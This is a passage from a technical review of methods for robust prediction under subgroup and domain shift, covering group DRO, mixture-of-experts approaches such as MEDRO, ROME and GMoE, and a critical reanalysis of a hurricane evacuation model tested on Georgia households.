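Yang and colleagues ran SubpopBench, the largest comparison of its time, training more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. The algorithms included group DRO, reweighting, resampling and several methods that try to work without group labels.

They distinguish four types of subgroup shift. To find which part of the network each type harms, they divided it into a feature extractor and a final classifier that turns features into a prediction, then rebalanced the training of one or the other. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to average-loss training.

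| Type of shift | In the training data | Rebalanced classifier | Rebalanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute, such as background, goes with the outcome | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some outcomes are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes never occur | −0.4 | −0.4 |

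With spurious correlations and class imbalance, ordinary training had already learned useful features, but the classifier used them poorly, which rebalancing can correct. Rebalancing can't help much with attributes that never occur in the training data, because there are no examples to give more weight to.

The full comparison of algorithms showed the same pattern. In the hardest setting, with no group labels in either the training or the validation data, existing methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and made attribute generalisation worse. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for average-loss training and 64.5% for group DRO, which treats each outcome class as a group when it has no group labels. The best method, at 66.2%, trains the whole network on the average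 loss and then refits only the classifier on balanced data.

The rule for choosing among trained models mattered more than most differences between algorithms. On six of the datasets, stopping training when overall validation accuracy peaked left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given. Stopping when accuracy in the worst outcome class peaked left it only 1.8 points below, and this rule needs no group labels. Tuning also mattered a great deal in the WhyShift tables, where robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

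Yang and colleagues also found that models with high worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. For example, if 10 of 100 patients are ill, a model that flags five of them and one healthy patient has an accuracy of 50% among the ill and 99% among the healthy, and a precision of 83%. A model that flags nine ill patients and 18 healthy ones raises worst-group accuracy to 80%, but its precision is only 33%. For planners with a limited number of buses, the second model might be the worse choice.

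### Which groups to use

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) show in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that rebalancing the training data between two groups, such as men and women, can make matters worse, though it is a common response to a gap between them. They trained 306 models on digit images, chest X-rays, celebrity portraits and online comments, varying the groups they gave to group DRO, resampling and two other methods.

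In the X-ray task, a model predicts whether a patient has fluid around the lungs. Alloula and colleagues selected the training data so that having a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data, pacemakers and diagnosis were unrelated. The other datasets had the same structure, with a shortcut whose strength depended on a second attribute. The table gives results for groups defined by that second attribute, averaged over the four datasets and two methods, group DRO and resampling.

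| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Second attribute, such as sex | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Second attribute and outcome | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Shortcut and outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Shortcut, second attribute and outcome | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by sex was no better at closing the gap between the sexes than grouping at random, because reweighting changes the proportions between groups but not the composition of each group. However men and women are weighted, pacemakers still match the diagnosis in at least 80% of cases. Grouping patients by both pacemaker and diagnosis, with equal weights, lowers the match to 50%, as in the test data. Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test data, and this closely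 tracked the models' scores.

The choice of attribute also matters for experts. One of the methods tested gives each group its own classifier on top of shared features. With one classifier for patients with pacemakers and another for those without, its AUROC on the X-rays was 0.07 higher than with average-loss training. Dividing the classifiers by the second attribute consistently hurt performance.

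Moderate labeling errors did less harm. Group DRO and resampling kept most of their benefit with up to 10% of the shortcut labels wrong, and splitting groups more finely made little difference. These experiments cover only shortcuts, and the researchers knew the cause because they had added it themselves. An analyst who only sees that a model does badly in Georgia doesn't know whether "Georgia" is the right group to train on.

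### A classifier for each environment

*Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) combines group DRO with experts in a method called MEDRO. The experts are classifiers ("heads") on top of shared features, one for each of m environments, such as hospitals or picture backgrounds.

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the mean loss when head i predicts cases from environment j. With three environments there are nine such pairings, three matched and six mismatched. Training solves

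$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{i,i}\;+\;\gamma\,\max_{i,j} R_{i,j}$$

The first term trains each head to do well in its own environment. The second limits the worst loss across all m² pairings of heads and environments, because a case may reach the wrong head at test time. As in group DRO, the algorithm replaces the hard maximum with weights that grow exponentially with the losses.

The planners' example shows what this insurance costs. Give each regime its own head, with slopes w and −w. The objective becomes 2(1 − w)² + γ(1 + w)², and its minimum is at

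$$w = \frac{2-\gamma}{2+\gamma}$$

With γ = 1, which Jeong and colleagues used in their benchmark tests, the slopes are ⅓ and −⅓. A household's error is 0.44 if it is sent to the right head and 1.78 if it is sent to the wrong one. Without the second term, the errors would be 0 and 4. The best γ depends on how reliable the routing is. If the routing is correct nine times in ten, the best slopes are 0.8 and −0.8, which correspond to a γ of about 0.22.

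MEDRO does not need environment labels at test time. By default, it averages the heads' outputs. When the heads are linear, as they usually are in this design, their average is also a linear function of the same features, so the default model makes predictions as a single global model and its experts matter only during training. For the planners, averaging slopes of ⅓ and −⅓ gives zero again. The alternative to averaging is a router, which Jeong and colleagues trained afterwards on validation data with known environments.

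The first comparison used a strong penalty on large parameter values. On the portraits, accuracy in the worst group was 39.2% with average-loss training, 85.7% with group DRO and 89.4% with MEDRO. On the bird pictures, it was 23.5%, 84.1% and 86.3%. MEDRO's average accuracy was 1.5 to 1.9 points below group DRO's. Adding a penalty that forced the heads to become alike lowered MEDRO's worst-group accuracy on the birds from 86.3% to 83.9%, so the differences between heads seem to help.

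MEDRO was also tested on hospitals, camera sites and countries absent from training. It detected tumours in tissue from a new hospital with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for average-loss training that started from the same kind of pretrained network. On wildlife photographs the two methods were nearly equal, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and the share of true cases found) of 31.5 for MEDRO and 31.0 for average-loss training. For wealth estimated from satellite images, the correlation with measured wealth in the worst group was 0.49 for MEDRO and 0.45 for average-loss training.

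MEDRO assigns its experts by recorded environment, which for hospitals or countries means where the data came from. Its training does not check whether data from two hospitals follow the same rule, or whether data from a single hospital follow two different rules.

### Groups that the model finds itself

In *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness under Latent Heterogeneity*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a mixture model to identify hidden groups instead of using the recorded ones. Their method, ROME, has a linear version and a neural one.

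The linear version starts with expectation-maximisation. It models each person's chance of belonging to each hidden group from sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age, and fits a separate regression to each group. It then blends the regressions with weights $v_j$ that are the same for everybody, choosing them to minimise

$$\sum_{j,k} v_j\,v_k\,\Gamma_{j,k}$$

where $\Gamma_{j,k}$ is the average product of the predictions for groups j and k. The blend protects against an unfavourable mix of the groups, but it is once more a global model. For slopes of 1 and −1, the sum is $(v_1 - v_2)^2$, so the weights are equal and the blended slope is zero.

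In simulations with four hidden groups, the worst group's squared error was 32.6 with the blend and 36.6 with one regression for everybody. On three real datasets the linear version failed because either the groups' regressions became identical or the algorithm did not converge. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak group structure and the lack of a good starting guess.

The neural version keeps a router at prediction time. The router sees the sensitive attributes, either alone or with all the other inputs, while the experts see only the other inputs. A person's race can thus affect which expert makes the prediction but is not an input to any expert. The loss is

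$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{avg}} + \alpha\,\max_j L_j$$

where $L_j$ is expert j's loss on the cases for which its weight exceeds 0.1, with each case's error multiplied by that weight. Li and colleagues set α to 0.05, so the worst group gets only a small extra push.

Under this definition, the router can lower the penalty without improving any prediction. Suppose half the cases have an error of 1 and half an error of 3. If the router sends each half to its own expert, the worst $L_j$ is 3. If it gives both experts equal weight on every case, each $L_j$ is half the average error, or 1, so the penalty falls by two thirds. A small α limits the incentive to spread each group across the experts, but it also limits the protection for the worst-off group.

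The table gives the worst subgroup's squared errors in predicting first-year law school grades, local violent crime rates and personal income. Since nobody knows the true hidden groups, Li and colleagues measured errors in named subgroups based on attributes such as sex, race and age.

| Model | Law school | Crime | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all inputs | 0.8184 | 0.0285 | 0.0046 |
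| Ordinary network, no sensitive inputs | 0.8300 | 0.0326 | 0.0053 |
| Ordinary mixture, all inputs | 0.8233 | 0.0286 | 0.0048 |
| ROME, router sees sensitive inputs only | 0.8144 | 0.0287 | 0.0047 |
| ROME, router sees all inputs | 0.8127 | 0.0271 | 0.0049 |

The paper reports statistically significant improvements on all three datasets, but it compares ROME with the network that had no access to the sensitive attributes ROME's router uses. Compared with the ordinary network with all inputs, the better ROME version reduced the worst subgroup's error by 0.7% on the law school data and 5% on the crime data, but increased it by 2% on the income data. On the law school data, the ordinary network also explained more of the variation in the worst subgroup. ROME may still be attractive where the law forbids using sensitive attributes directly in a prediction. Li and colleagues did not test it on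 a different population.

### Experts as the groups, and caution at test time

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) treats the experts of a language model as the groups. Load balancing ensures that every expert receives some tokens (fragments of text), but not that an expert performs well when the router picks it by mistake. The method attributes the loss on each token to the experts that helped process it, in proportion to their routing weights and the size of their outputs. Training then puts more weight on experts with high attributed loss.

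In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seven language tasks from 66.3% to 67.7%. In a smaller model, Teng and colleagues forced the router to use experts from the middle of its ranking. The loss rose from about 3.2 to 7.2 with ordinary training and to 7.1 with theirs, so bad routing still did a lot of harm.

The worst-case part of the method may not be responsible for the gain. At the step size that worked best in the smaller model, one expert would get twice another's weight only if its charge were more than 600 higher. Token losses are around 2 or 3, so the weights probably stay almost equal unless the experts' outputs are very large. When Teng and colleagues left output size out of the charge, the gain on five tasks shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4.

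The charge is also a total, not an average per token. If we ignore output size, an expert that handles 20% of the tokens at a loss of 2 has a charge of 0.40, while one that handles 1% at a loss of 5 has a charge of 0.05. An expert that serves a rare group could therefore get little help. Teng and colleagues did not test rare domains.

Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, address the worst case only at test time. They work on language tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where models rely on shortcuts like the number of shared words. They train a mixture on the average loss, with a penalty when the router assigns similar expert weights to different inputs. The penalty excludes each input's closest matches, so that similar inputs can share an expert. It discourages the router from giving every expert equal weight on every input, which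 load balancing allows.

Different experts are meant to rely on different features. When a shift may have made some features misleading, the method combines the experts' predictions pessimistically, without assuming that the features the router favours still work. Honda and colleagues report substantially better results under such shifts. The method needs neither group labels nor shifted data for tuning, and users can turn off the pessimism when they expect familiar cases.

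### How much the experts add

Jeong and colleagues' test on eight SubpopBench datasets comes closest to separating the effect of experts from that of the objective. All the methods had group labels for both training and validation. One control was a group DRO model with as many heads as MEDRO, but its heads differed only in their random starting values. The strongest competing method, LISA, trains a single model on blends of cases from different groups.

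| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | 67.4% |
| Group DRO with several heads | 67.8% |
| Reweighting | 68.7% |
| LISA | 69.3% |
| MEDRO, heads averaged | 69.5% |
| MEDRO with a router | 70.0% |

The full MEDRO model with its router does 12.4 points better than a model trained on average loss. Reweighting a single global model achieves 11.1 of those points. Extra heads without any specialisation add 0.4 points to group DRO, and MEDRO's way of training them adds another 1.7. Jeong and colleagues credit the 1.7 points to the guard against mismatched pairings, but the control also lacked heads that specialise by environment, so that specialisation could also explain the gain. The router, which makes MEDRO a mixture of experts at prediction time, adds half a point.

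Almost two thirds of MEDRO's lead over group DRO comes from two datasets, the bird pictures and the animal pictures in Living17. Living17 has no recorded attributes, so the gain there is weak evidence for specialising by environment. On the bird pictures, LISA beat MEDRO by about five points. Group labels helped more than any of these refinements. In Yang and colleagues' results, group DRO without group labels averaged 60.9% on the same eight datasets.

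Li and colleagues' table allows a similar comparison for hidden groups. With the same inputs and average-loss training, the ordinary mixture did no better than the ordinary network on the worst subgroup in any of the three datasets. In ROME, the worst subgroup's error fell as they raised α and levelled off at around 0.1 to 0.2, which again suggests that the objective matters more than the architecture.

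The SubpopBench results come from images and text, where one good rule can usually serve every group. Better weights can then provide most of the improvement, and there are few conflicts between groups for experts to resolve. When groups need conflicting rules, as in the planners' example, better weights alone are not enough.

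## A test on hurricane evacuation decisions

Evacuation may be a case where groups do need conflicting rules. Qian and Dong argue that similar households make different decisions in different states, and that a global model therefore learns the dominant response and misrepresents vulnerable groups. Their mixture-of-experts model, PASM, scored highest in their main comparison on households in Georgia. An earlier study of Florida alone gives a clearer idea of what those rules might be.

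### Two kinds of household in Florida

Wong, Pel and colleagues (2020), in *Fleeing from hurricane Irma*, fitted a latent class model to the answers of 645 people affected by the storm, 368 of whom had left home. The model is a small mixture of experts whose router estimates each person's chance of belonging to one of two classes from their circumstances and their worries about the hurricane. Each class has its own rule for the chance of leaving with and without a mandatory evacuation order. The chances in the table are calculated from the published coefficients.

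| Class | Share of the sample | Leaves without an order | Leaves with an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation-reluctant | 45% | 5% | 28% |
| Evacuation-keen | 55% | 92% | 92% |

An evacuation order makes reluctant people more than five times as likely to leave and has almost no effect on keen people. People were more likely to be keen if they expected serious damage or injury, or if they lived in southwest Florida, where Irma came ashore. They were more likely to be reluctant if they had evacuated before, had lived in the county for over ten years, or worried about the cost of lodging.

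The evidence that these are two real regimes is indirect. With a yes-or-no outcome, data can't separate regimes unless the modeller restricts the model. This model lets evacuation orders affect only the decision and everything else affect only the class, and a different restriction might produce different classes. The classes also nearly repeat the outcome, since about 92% of people in one class evacuated, compared with about 15% in the other. The model was fitted to all 645 people, so it isn't clear how well it would predict anyone else's decision.

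The sample was 94% white and 82% female, so it offers little evidence about minority subgroups. About 57% of respondents had evacuated, compared with 32% of Florida residents in a telephone poll. Wong and colleagues caution that the model would have to be tested on other disasters and datasets to show whether it generalises. If households everywhere fall into the same two classes, keen and reluctant to evacuate, and each class follows the same rules everywhere, researchers could adapt the model to Georgia by estimating only each class's share of the population there.

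### The Harvey and Irma survey

Qian and Dong used a survey described in *Experience, risk, warnings, and demographics* (2019). It targeted 12 counties in Texas, 23 counties in Florida and 27 ZIP codes in Georgia that had evacuation orders during Harvey or Irma. Members of an online panel answered it between 14 and 21 December 2017, about three months after the storms. Of the 822 respondents, 330 had evacuated and 492 had stayed.

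*Evacuate or not?* (Sankar, 2019) lists the survey questions. Respondents reported how often officials had asked them to leave, how well they had prepared and how many people in their area they thought had left. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much risk the approaching storm had seemed to pose. They gave these ratings months later, so some may have adjusted their memory of the risk to fit whether they had left.

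Younger adults and people with children were more likely to leave, as were those who heard more orders or saw more risk. Sex, race, education and past experience of hurricanes were unrelated to the decision. Sankar reports that a logistic regression classified 75.8% of respondents correctly, after excluding 301 who had skipped a question used in the model. A more complex model, which followed each household through four stages of the approaching storm, averaged 71.8% accuracy on respondents who were not used to fit it. Predicting that everyone stays would be correct for 59.9% of respondents.

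### A drop in Georgia but not in Texas

Qian and Dong's main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP is the number of households the model correctly predicted would leave, and TN is the number it correctly predicted would stay. FP is the number it predicted would leave but that stayed, and FN is the number it predicted would stay but that left. A score of 1 means every prediction is right, 0 means no relation between predictions and outcomes, and −1 means every prediction is wrong. If 13 households leave and 13 stay, a model that correctly predicts ten in each group scores (100 − 9)/169, or 0.54. A model that always predicts "stay" scores 0 by convention, however many households stay.

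They first gave three models data from 100 Florida households each and tested them on households in all three states. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, and GPT-5-mini is a small general-purpose language model.

| Trained on 100 Florida households | Florida | Texas | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.325 |
| TabPFN | 0.757 | 0.717 | 0.313 |
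| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.571 |

Scores barely fell in the transfer to Texas, even though most Texans in the survey had faced a different hurricane. In Georgia, XGBoost's score fell by more than half. Qian and Dong conclude that Georgians follow different rules, a conditional shift like those in the census tables. To support this, they compared the predicted chance of leaving for identical household profiles in different states. For most profiles the chance was 30 to 45 percentage points higher in Georgia, but for some it was lower.

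Much of that difference may come from Georgia's higher overall evacuation rate. According to the paper, 70% of the Georgians left, compared with 33% of the people in the other two states, a gap of 37 points. Adding one constant to every Georgian household's score would therefore remove most of the difference between the states. But a constant would not change the order in which a model ranks households, so it can't explain why XGBoost's AUROC, which depends only on that order, also fell from 0.944 in Florida to 0.719 in Georgia.

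The ranking could be worse in Georgia because the rule is different there or because Georgians' decisions are harder to predict from these questions. Training on Georgians should help distinguish the two explanations. If Georgia had its own rule, training on 100 Georgian households should produce better predictions there than training on 100 from Florida. But XGBoost scored 0.224, TabPFN 0.274 and GPT-5-mini 0.295 when trained and tested in Georgia, all below their scores when trained in Florida.

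Qian and Dong attribute the result to several hidden subgroups in Georgia, which 100 households are too few to represent. This is possible, but noisier decisions in Georgia would produce the same result without any subgroups. If the noise variance were four times as high in Georgia, 100 Georgians would be about as informative as 25 Floridians for estimating a slope. A model trained on the Florida sample would then learn the shared rule better than one trained on the Georgia sample, but both would still predict Georgians' decisions badly. For TabPFN, the results from the two training sets, 0.313 and 0.274, also differ by less than the spread between repeated runs.

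The survey also didn't record whether an evacuation order applied to each address. The Georgia respondents came from ZIP codes under evacuation orders, while those in Florida and Texas came from whole counties, and an order may cover only part of a county. Of the 492 people who stayed, 118 said they had received no order or didn't think they were in an evacuation zone. Adding this variable might remove some of the apparent difference in rules, as adding English proficiency did for Liu and colleagues in Puerto Rico.

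Differences in perceived risk do not seem to explain why the Florida-trained models do poorly in Georgia. Qian and Dong gave the models each Georgian's own rating of the risk, so the models no longer had to infer it from other answers. XGBoost's score rose only from 0.325 to 0.349 and TabPFN's from 0.313 to 0.335. GPT-5-mini's score rose more, from 0.571 to 0.629.

### From clusters to formulas

PASM builds its experts from Florida and Texas data, then adapts them to Georgia. It first sorts the households in those two states into clusters. The UMAP algorithm compresses each household's answers into a few dimensions while keeping similar households close together, and a second algorithm, HDBSCAN, treats each dense region as a cluster.

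It then uses symbolic regression to find formulas for each cluster and for the source sample as a whole. Symbolic regression searches for the form of the equation as well as the numbers in it, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers in a fixed equation. The program starts with many candidate formulas, then repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones, and a language model occasionally proposes the change. After 40 rounds, it keeps the five formulas with the best balance of accuracy and length.

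The last step trains two small neural networks together. The router weights the formulas for each household, and the other network sets the numbers inside each formula. Both use the household's answers. Qian and Dong trained them on the 15% of Florida and Texas households they had held back, plus 100 households from Georgia.

The most common formula is

$$\frac{\text{share of neighbours who left}}{c} - \log(\text{age})$$

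with c at about 0.068. It serves five clusters, which include young fathers, young divorced people, widowed women and older married men. The youngest cluster has a simpler formula that adds the neighbours' share to the number of times officials asked the household to leave. Four other clusters have a formula with eight inputs, including marital status and education, that uses cosines and fourth roots. Qian and Dong interpret the three as distinct ways of deciding: following others, weighing others' behaviour against the reluctance that comes with age, and combining many sources of risk.

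Readable rules help planners, who can see at once that the neighbours' share matters most. If the share runs from 0 to 1 and age is in years, a difference of just over four percentage points in the share outweighs the difference between ages 33 and 63. But c varies by household, so two households with the same formula can respond very differently to their neighbours.

### The scores in Georgia

The next table gives the scores on households in Georgia that Qian and Dong kept out of training. Each variant of PASM lacks part of the full model.

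| Model | Matthews correlation | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASM | 0.607 | 0.840 | 76.9% |
| Plain average of five formulas, no router | 0.548 | 0.769 | 73.1% |
| Router with logistic regressions as experts | 0.434 | 0.752 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.434 | 0.692 | 69.2% |
| XGBoost | 0.404 | 0.680 | 69.2% |
| Router, numbers in the formulas fixed | 0.389 | 0.763 | 69.2% |
| Router, numbers retuned but the same for everybody | 0.365 | 0.828 | 65.4% |
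| TabPFN | 0.333 | 0.751 | 65.4% |
| Best single formula | 0.234 | 0.766 | 61.5% |

PASM scored best on every measure. Methods designed to adapt from a few examples did no better than XGBoost, averaging between 0.280 and 0.314, and a separate logistic regression for each cluster averaged 0.346. Replacing PASM's clusters with six groups based on age and education gave a score of 0.457, which suggests that useful groupings combine people from different demographic groups.

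The paper also emphasises how little PASM loses on new data. Its score fell by 9%, from 0.669 on the data used to tune it to 0.607 on the test, while XGBoost's fell by 55%. These figures measure different things, because XGBoost went from Florida data to a state that was not in its training data, whereas PASM's starting score already included the 100 Georgians it had trained on.

### A test of about 26 households

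Judging from the accuracies in the table, the Georgian test set was probably tiny. They take only five values, which correspond to 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 correct predictions out of 26. A test set of 52 would allow values in between, but none of the nine models has one.

The Matthews correlations are consistent with a test set of 13 evacuees and 13 stayers for every model except the one with logistic experts, whose accuracy implies 19 correct predictions and whose correlation implies 18. With 20 of 26 correct, a score of 0.607 requires all six errors to be of the same kind. A test set of 19 evacuees and 7 stayers could also produce that score, if the model were right about 13 of the evacuees and all the stayers. But XGBoost's 18 correct predictions could not produce its score of 0.404 on that test set, however they were divided between the two groups.

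If this is right, PASM was correct about everybody in one group and only 7 of the 13 in the other. The scores would be the same whichever group had the six errors, but the consequences would differ. If the errors were among households that stayed, PASM identified every household that left and wrongly predicted that six others would leave. If they were among households that left, it missed nearly half the evacuees.

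An even split is also slightly odd. If 70% of Georgians left, a random sample of 26 would include about 18 evacuees, so the researchers may have balanced the test set on purpose. The paper also describes Georgia as a place where most households stay, which contradicts the 70% figure.

With so few households, the large differences in Matthews correlation come from very few predictions. PASM was right about 20 households, the plain average of five formulas about 19, XGBoost and GPT-5-mini about 18, and the best single formula about 16. If PASM and XGBoost disagreed on only two households, a paired significance test would give a p-value of 0.5, and any further disagreement would raise it. For PASM's four-household lead over the best single formula, the p-value would be at least 0.125. PASM's accuracy in a larger sample of similar households could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 89%.

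The same arithmetic applies to the test of how many Georgians are needed for tuning. With 20, 30, 50, 80 and 100 of them, PASM scored 0.426, 0.488, 0.548, 0.566 and 0.607, which Qian and Dong describe as steady improvement with diminishing returns. In a test set with two groups of 13 households, those scores correspond to 17, 18, 19, 20 and 20 correct predictions. The last increase, from 0.566 to 0.607, therefore reflects no additional correct predictions. The score rose because all six errors fell in one group, which this measure rewards.

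Repeated tests on different random splits would have shown how much PASM's score varies. The methods for adapting from a few examples were tested this way, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.16, but PASM has only a single score. If it varied as much, a different random sample of Georgians might nearly erase its lead over XGBoost, or double it.

### What the router contributed

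Even at face value, the scores give little support to routing between shared regimes. The most relevant version of PASM fixes the numbers in its formulas. It keeps the rules found in Florida and Texas and learns only how to combine them, using data that include the 100 Georgians. If Georgians followed the same rules in different proportions, this version should have predicted their decisions well. It scored 0.389, slightly below XGBoost and well below a plain average of five formulas with no router.

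The AUROC scores suggest a different explanation for what went wrong in Georgia: the best single formula ranked households reasonably well but put the threshold between "leave" and "stay" in the wrong place. It has the lowest Matthews correlation in the table, yet its AUROC of 0.766 is practically the same as that of the five-formula average (0.769) and better than XGBoost's. A misplaced threshold would be expected when a formula from states where a third of people left is used in a state where 70% did, and moving it could fix the problem.

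Retuning the numbers helped the ranking more. Retuning them while keeping them the same for every household raised AUROC from 0.763 to 0.828, and letting them vary by household added only another 0.012. That last gain is about two of the 169 possible pairs of 13 evacuees and 13 stayers. Qian and Dong attribute the shared numbers' low Matthews correlation, 0.365, to conflicts between subgroups that one set of numbers cannot resolve. If that were the whole explanation, the ranking should have worsened too. A badly placed threshold would again explain why the correlation was low even though the ranking improved.

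The test lacks a fair control, which would be a single formula with numbers that vary with the household's answers, tuned on the same households and without a router. Such numbers already let one formula follow different rules for different people. The single-formula baseline was also weak because its search took only 1,718 seconds, compared with 24,699 for the complete model.

GPT-5-mini's results are a further reason for doubt. In the first experiment it scored 0.571 in Georgia, close to PASM's score, with examples only from Florida. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 78.7%, which is not a multiple of 1/26 and so must come from a test set other than the 26 households. On what seem to be those households, it scored 0.434. Still, a global model can apparently transfer much better than XGBoost did if it has outside knowledge of how people respond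 to hazards. *From Perceptions to Decisions*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, takes this further for wildfires by building theories of human behaviour into a language model's reasoning.

It is also unclear from the results whether the router sorts people by regime or by origin. Qian and Dong describe each cluster by age, sex, education and similar traits, but not by state. A Floridian and a Georgian in the same cluster might share a rule, or might only have formulas of the same form with different numbers. The clusters are fairly stable when only the random starting point changes. When the sample of households changes as well, the number of clusters ranges from five to ten and is most often six, whereas the published profiles describe ten.

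### A variable known only after the storm

All three kinds of formula use the share of neighbours who left. Sankar calculated this from the survey as the percentage of other respondents in the same ZIP code who had evacuated. If PASM's version is the same, nobody knows its value until people have decided whether to leave, so planners could not use it to book buses three days before landfall. They might substitute a forecast of the neighbours' behaviour, but that is close to what they want the model to predict.

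The variable also depends on how the survey chose its respondents. If the evacuation rates of 70% and 33% hold for the full survey, it included roughly 160 Georgians, or about six for each of the 27 ZIP codes. The other 660 or so respondents lived in 35 counties that together have far more ZIP codes, so many must have had few or no other respondents nearby. The same value of the variable can therefore mean different things in different states.

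A more troubling possibility is that the share included the household's own answer. It would then repeat the outcome for anyone who was the only respondent in a ZIP code. Models would do very well in Florida and Texas, where this would be common, and poorly in Georgia, even when trained there. Qian and Dong's results show this pattern. XGBoost reached 86% accuracy in Florida after training on only 100 households, compared with 76% for Sankar's regression, which did not use this variable and had several times as many respondents.

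This is a conjecture, and Sankar's description counts against it by referring to other people in the ZIP code. Neighbours' decisions could also be very informative simply because neighbours face the same storm and hear the same orders. Goodie, Doshi and Sankar (2019) made the survey data public in *Experience-Based and Demographic Predictors of Evacuation Decisions in Hurricanes Harvey and Irma*, so anyone can check. If the gap between Florida and Georgia shrank when the models ran without this column, the case for different rules would be much weaker.

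### Vulnerable groups

Qian and Dong's larger claim is that routing serves people whom a global model misrepresents. To check for unfairness, they compared PASM's accuracy by race, sex, education and age, and found no statistically significant differences. The comparison covers 679 people, of whom PASM classified 88.5% correctly. The survey included only about 160 Georgians, so this group can't be the Georgian test set, and most of it must be Floridians and Texans whose answers the researchers had used to find the formulas.

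Accuracy on training data is a poor guide to how a model treats groups in a new state, where errors are more common and may fall on different people. Even on the training data, the differences between groups aren't clearly negligible. PASM was right about 91.4% of men and 86.7% of women, and a rough calculation suggests the gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nine points. The audit doesn't include these comparisons for XGBoost or any other global model, so it can't show that PASM treats any group better than they do. It also has no separate scores for groups within Georgia, where 26 households were too few for such scores to mean much.

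The survey has no questions about income or car ownership, so researchers can't use it to test whether PASM does better than a global model for households that need a bus, which are among those that most need help.

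## Tests on images from unseen domains

PASM's test in Georgia probably covered 26 households. Image benchmarks have thousands of pictures, and researchers can repeat a test on different target domains. They can also start networks with and without experts from the same pretrained model, which helps show what the experts add.

### Leaving one domain out

Most of this work uses DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021. Each of its datasets shows the same object categories in several "domains", or image sources. PACS has 9,991 images in seven categories, and its domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome has 65 categories in four styles, and DomainNet has 345 categories in six. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and TerraIncognita has camera-trap photographs of wild animals from four locations.

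In the leave-one-domain-out design, researchers train on all domains but one and measure accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this with each domain as the target and average the results. For example, a PACS model might have to classify sketches after training on photographs, art and cartoons. To choose when to stop training, researchers usually hold back some pictures from the training domains. A stricter version reserves a second unseen domain for that choice.

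The shift in DomainBed is mainly in the inputs, as in most image data, so there is little of the conflict between rules that makes the planners' problem hard. But the useful features vary by domain. For example, grey skin helps to identify an elephant in a photograph but not in a line drawing.

### Experts for parts of a picture

Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced GMoE, the starting point for much of this work, in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners*. They argue that a network transfers better if its structure resembles the rule that holds in every domain. For elephants, such a rule might be "if the animal has large ears, tusks and a trunk, it is an elephant". Checking for tusks involves another rule, "if this part of the picture shows teeth, examine their shape". A router and experts are a natural way to carry out such if-then rules.

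For a mixture of N experts, the theory measures how hard the rule is to learn by

$$(N+1)\times\max(\text{examples the router needs},\ \text{examples the hardest expert needs})$$

Adding experts helps only up to a point. Suppose a single expert would need 10,000 examples to learn all the parts, four experts would need at most 2,000 each, and the router always needs fewer. Going from one expert to four lowers the measure from 20,000 to 10,000. If further experts don't make the hardest part any easier, the measure returns to 20,000 with a total of nine.

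The same theory predicts failure when a network's structure suits a shortcut better than the real rule. Li and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data in which two cues each predicted the label perfectly. Two types of network each learned a different cue and failed completely when that cue became misleading. The theory doesn't guarantee that an expert will specialise in an elephant's trunk rather than its grey skin. It also assumes that the training domains contain the features needed in the target domain.

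GMoE starts from a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small square patches and processes them together. In two of the last layers, six experts replace the feed-forward network, and a router sends each patch to two of them. All six begin as copies of the pretrained network they replace. The router compares the direction of a patch's feature vector, ignoring its length, with a learned direction for each expert. Li and colleagues chose this design because they expected an ordinary linear router to sort by domain, for example by grouping clip-art elephants with other clip art. The change raised average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets by 0.8 points.

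To find out what the experts had learned, the researchers trained GMoE on bird photographs and three artificially restyled versions of each. The dataset marks the positions of 15 body parts, so they could record which expert the router selected for the patches around each part. In one example, two experts handled the background, a third the wings, beak and tail, and a fourth the legs. The same expert usually handled a given part in all four styles.

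This is some of the clearest evidence that a router can ignore an image's origin, although the restyled pictures also keep every part in the same place, so position alone could explain some of the agreement. Li and colleagues' tally over the training pictures is more persuasive because the birds in them have different poses. Each expert concentrated on particular body parts, and similar parts, such as the two wings, went to the same expert. But GMoE routes patches of a picture, and specializing in beaks is very different from specializing in a subgroup of people, such as reluctant households.

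### How much the transformer contributes

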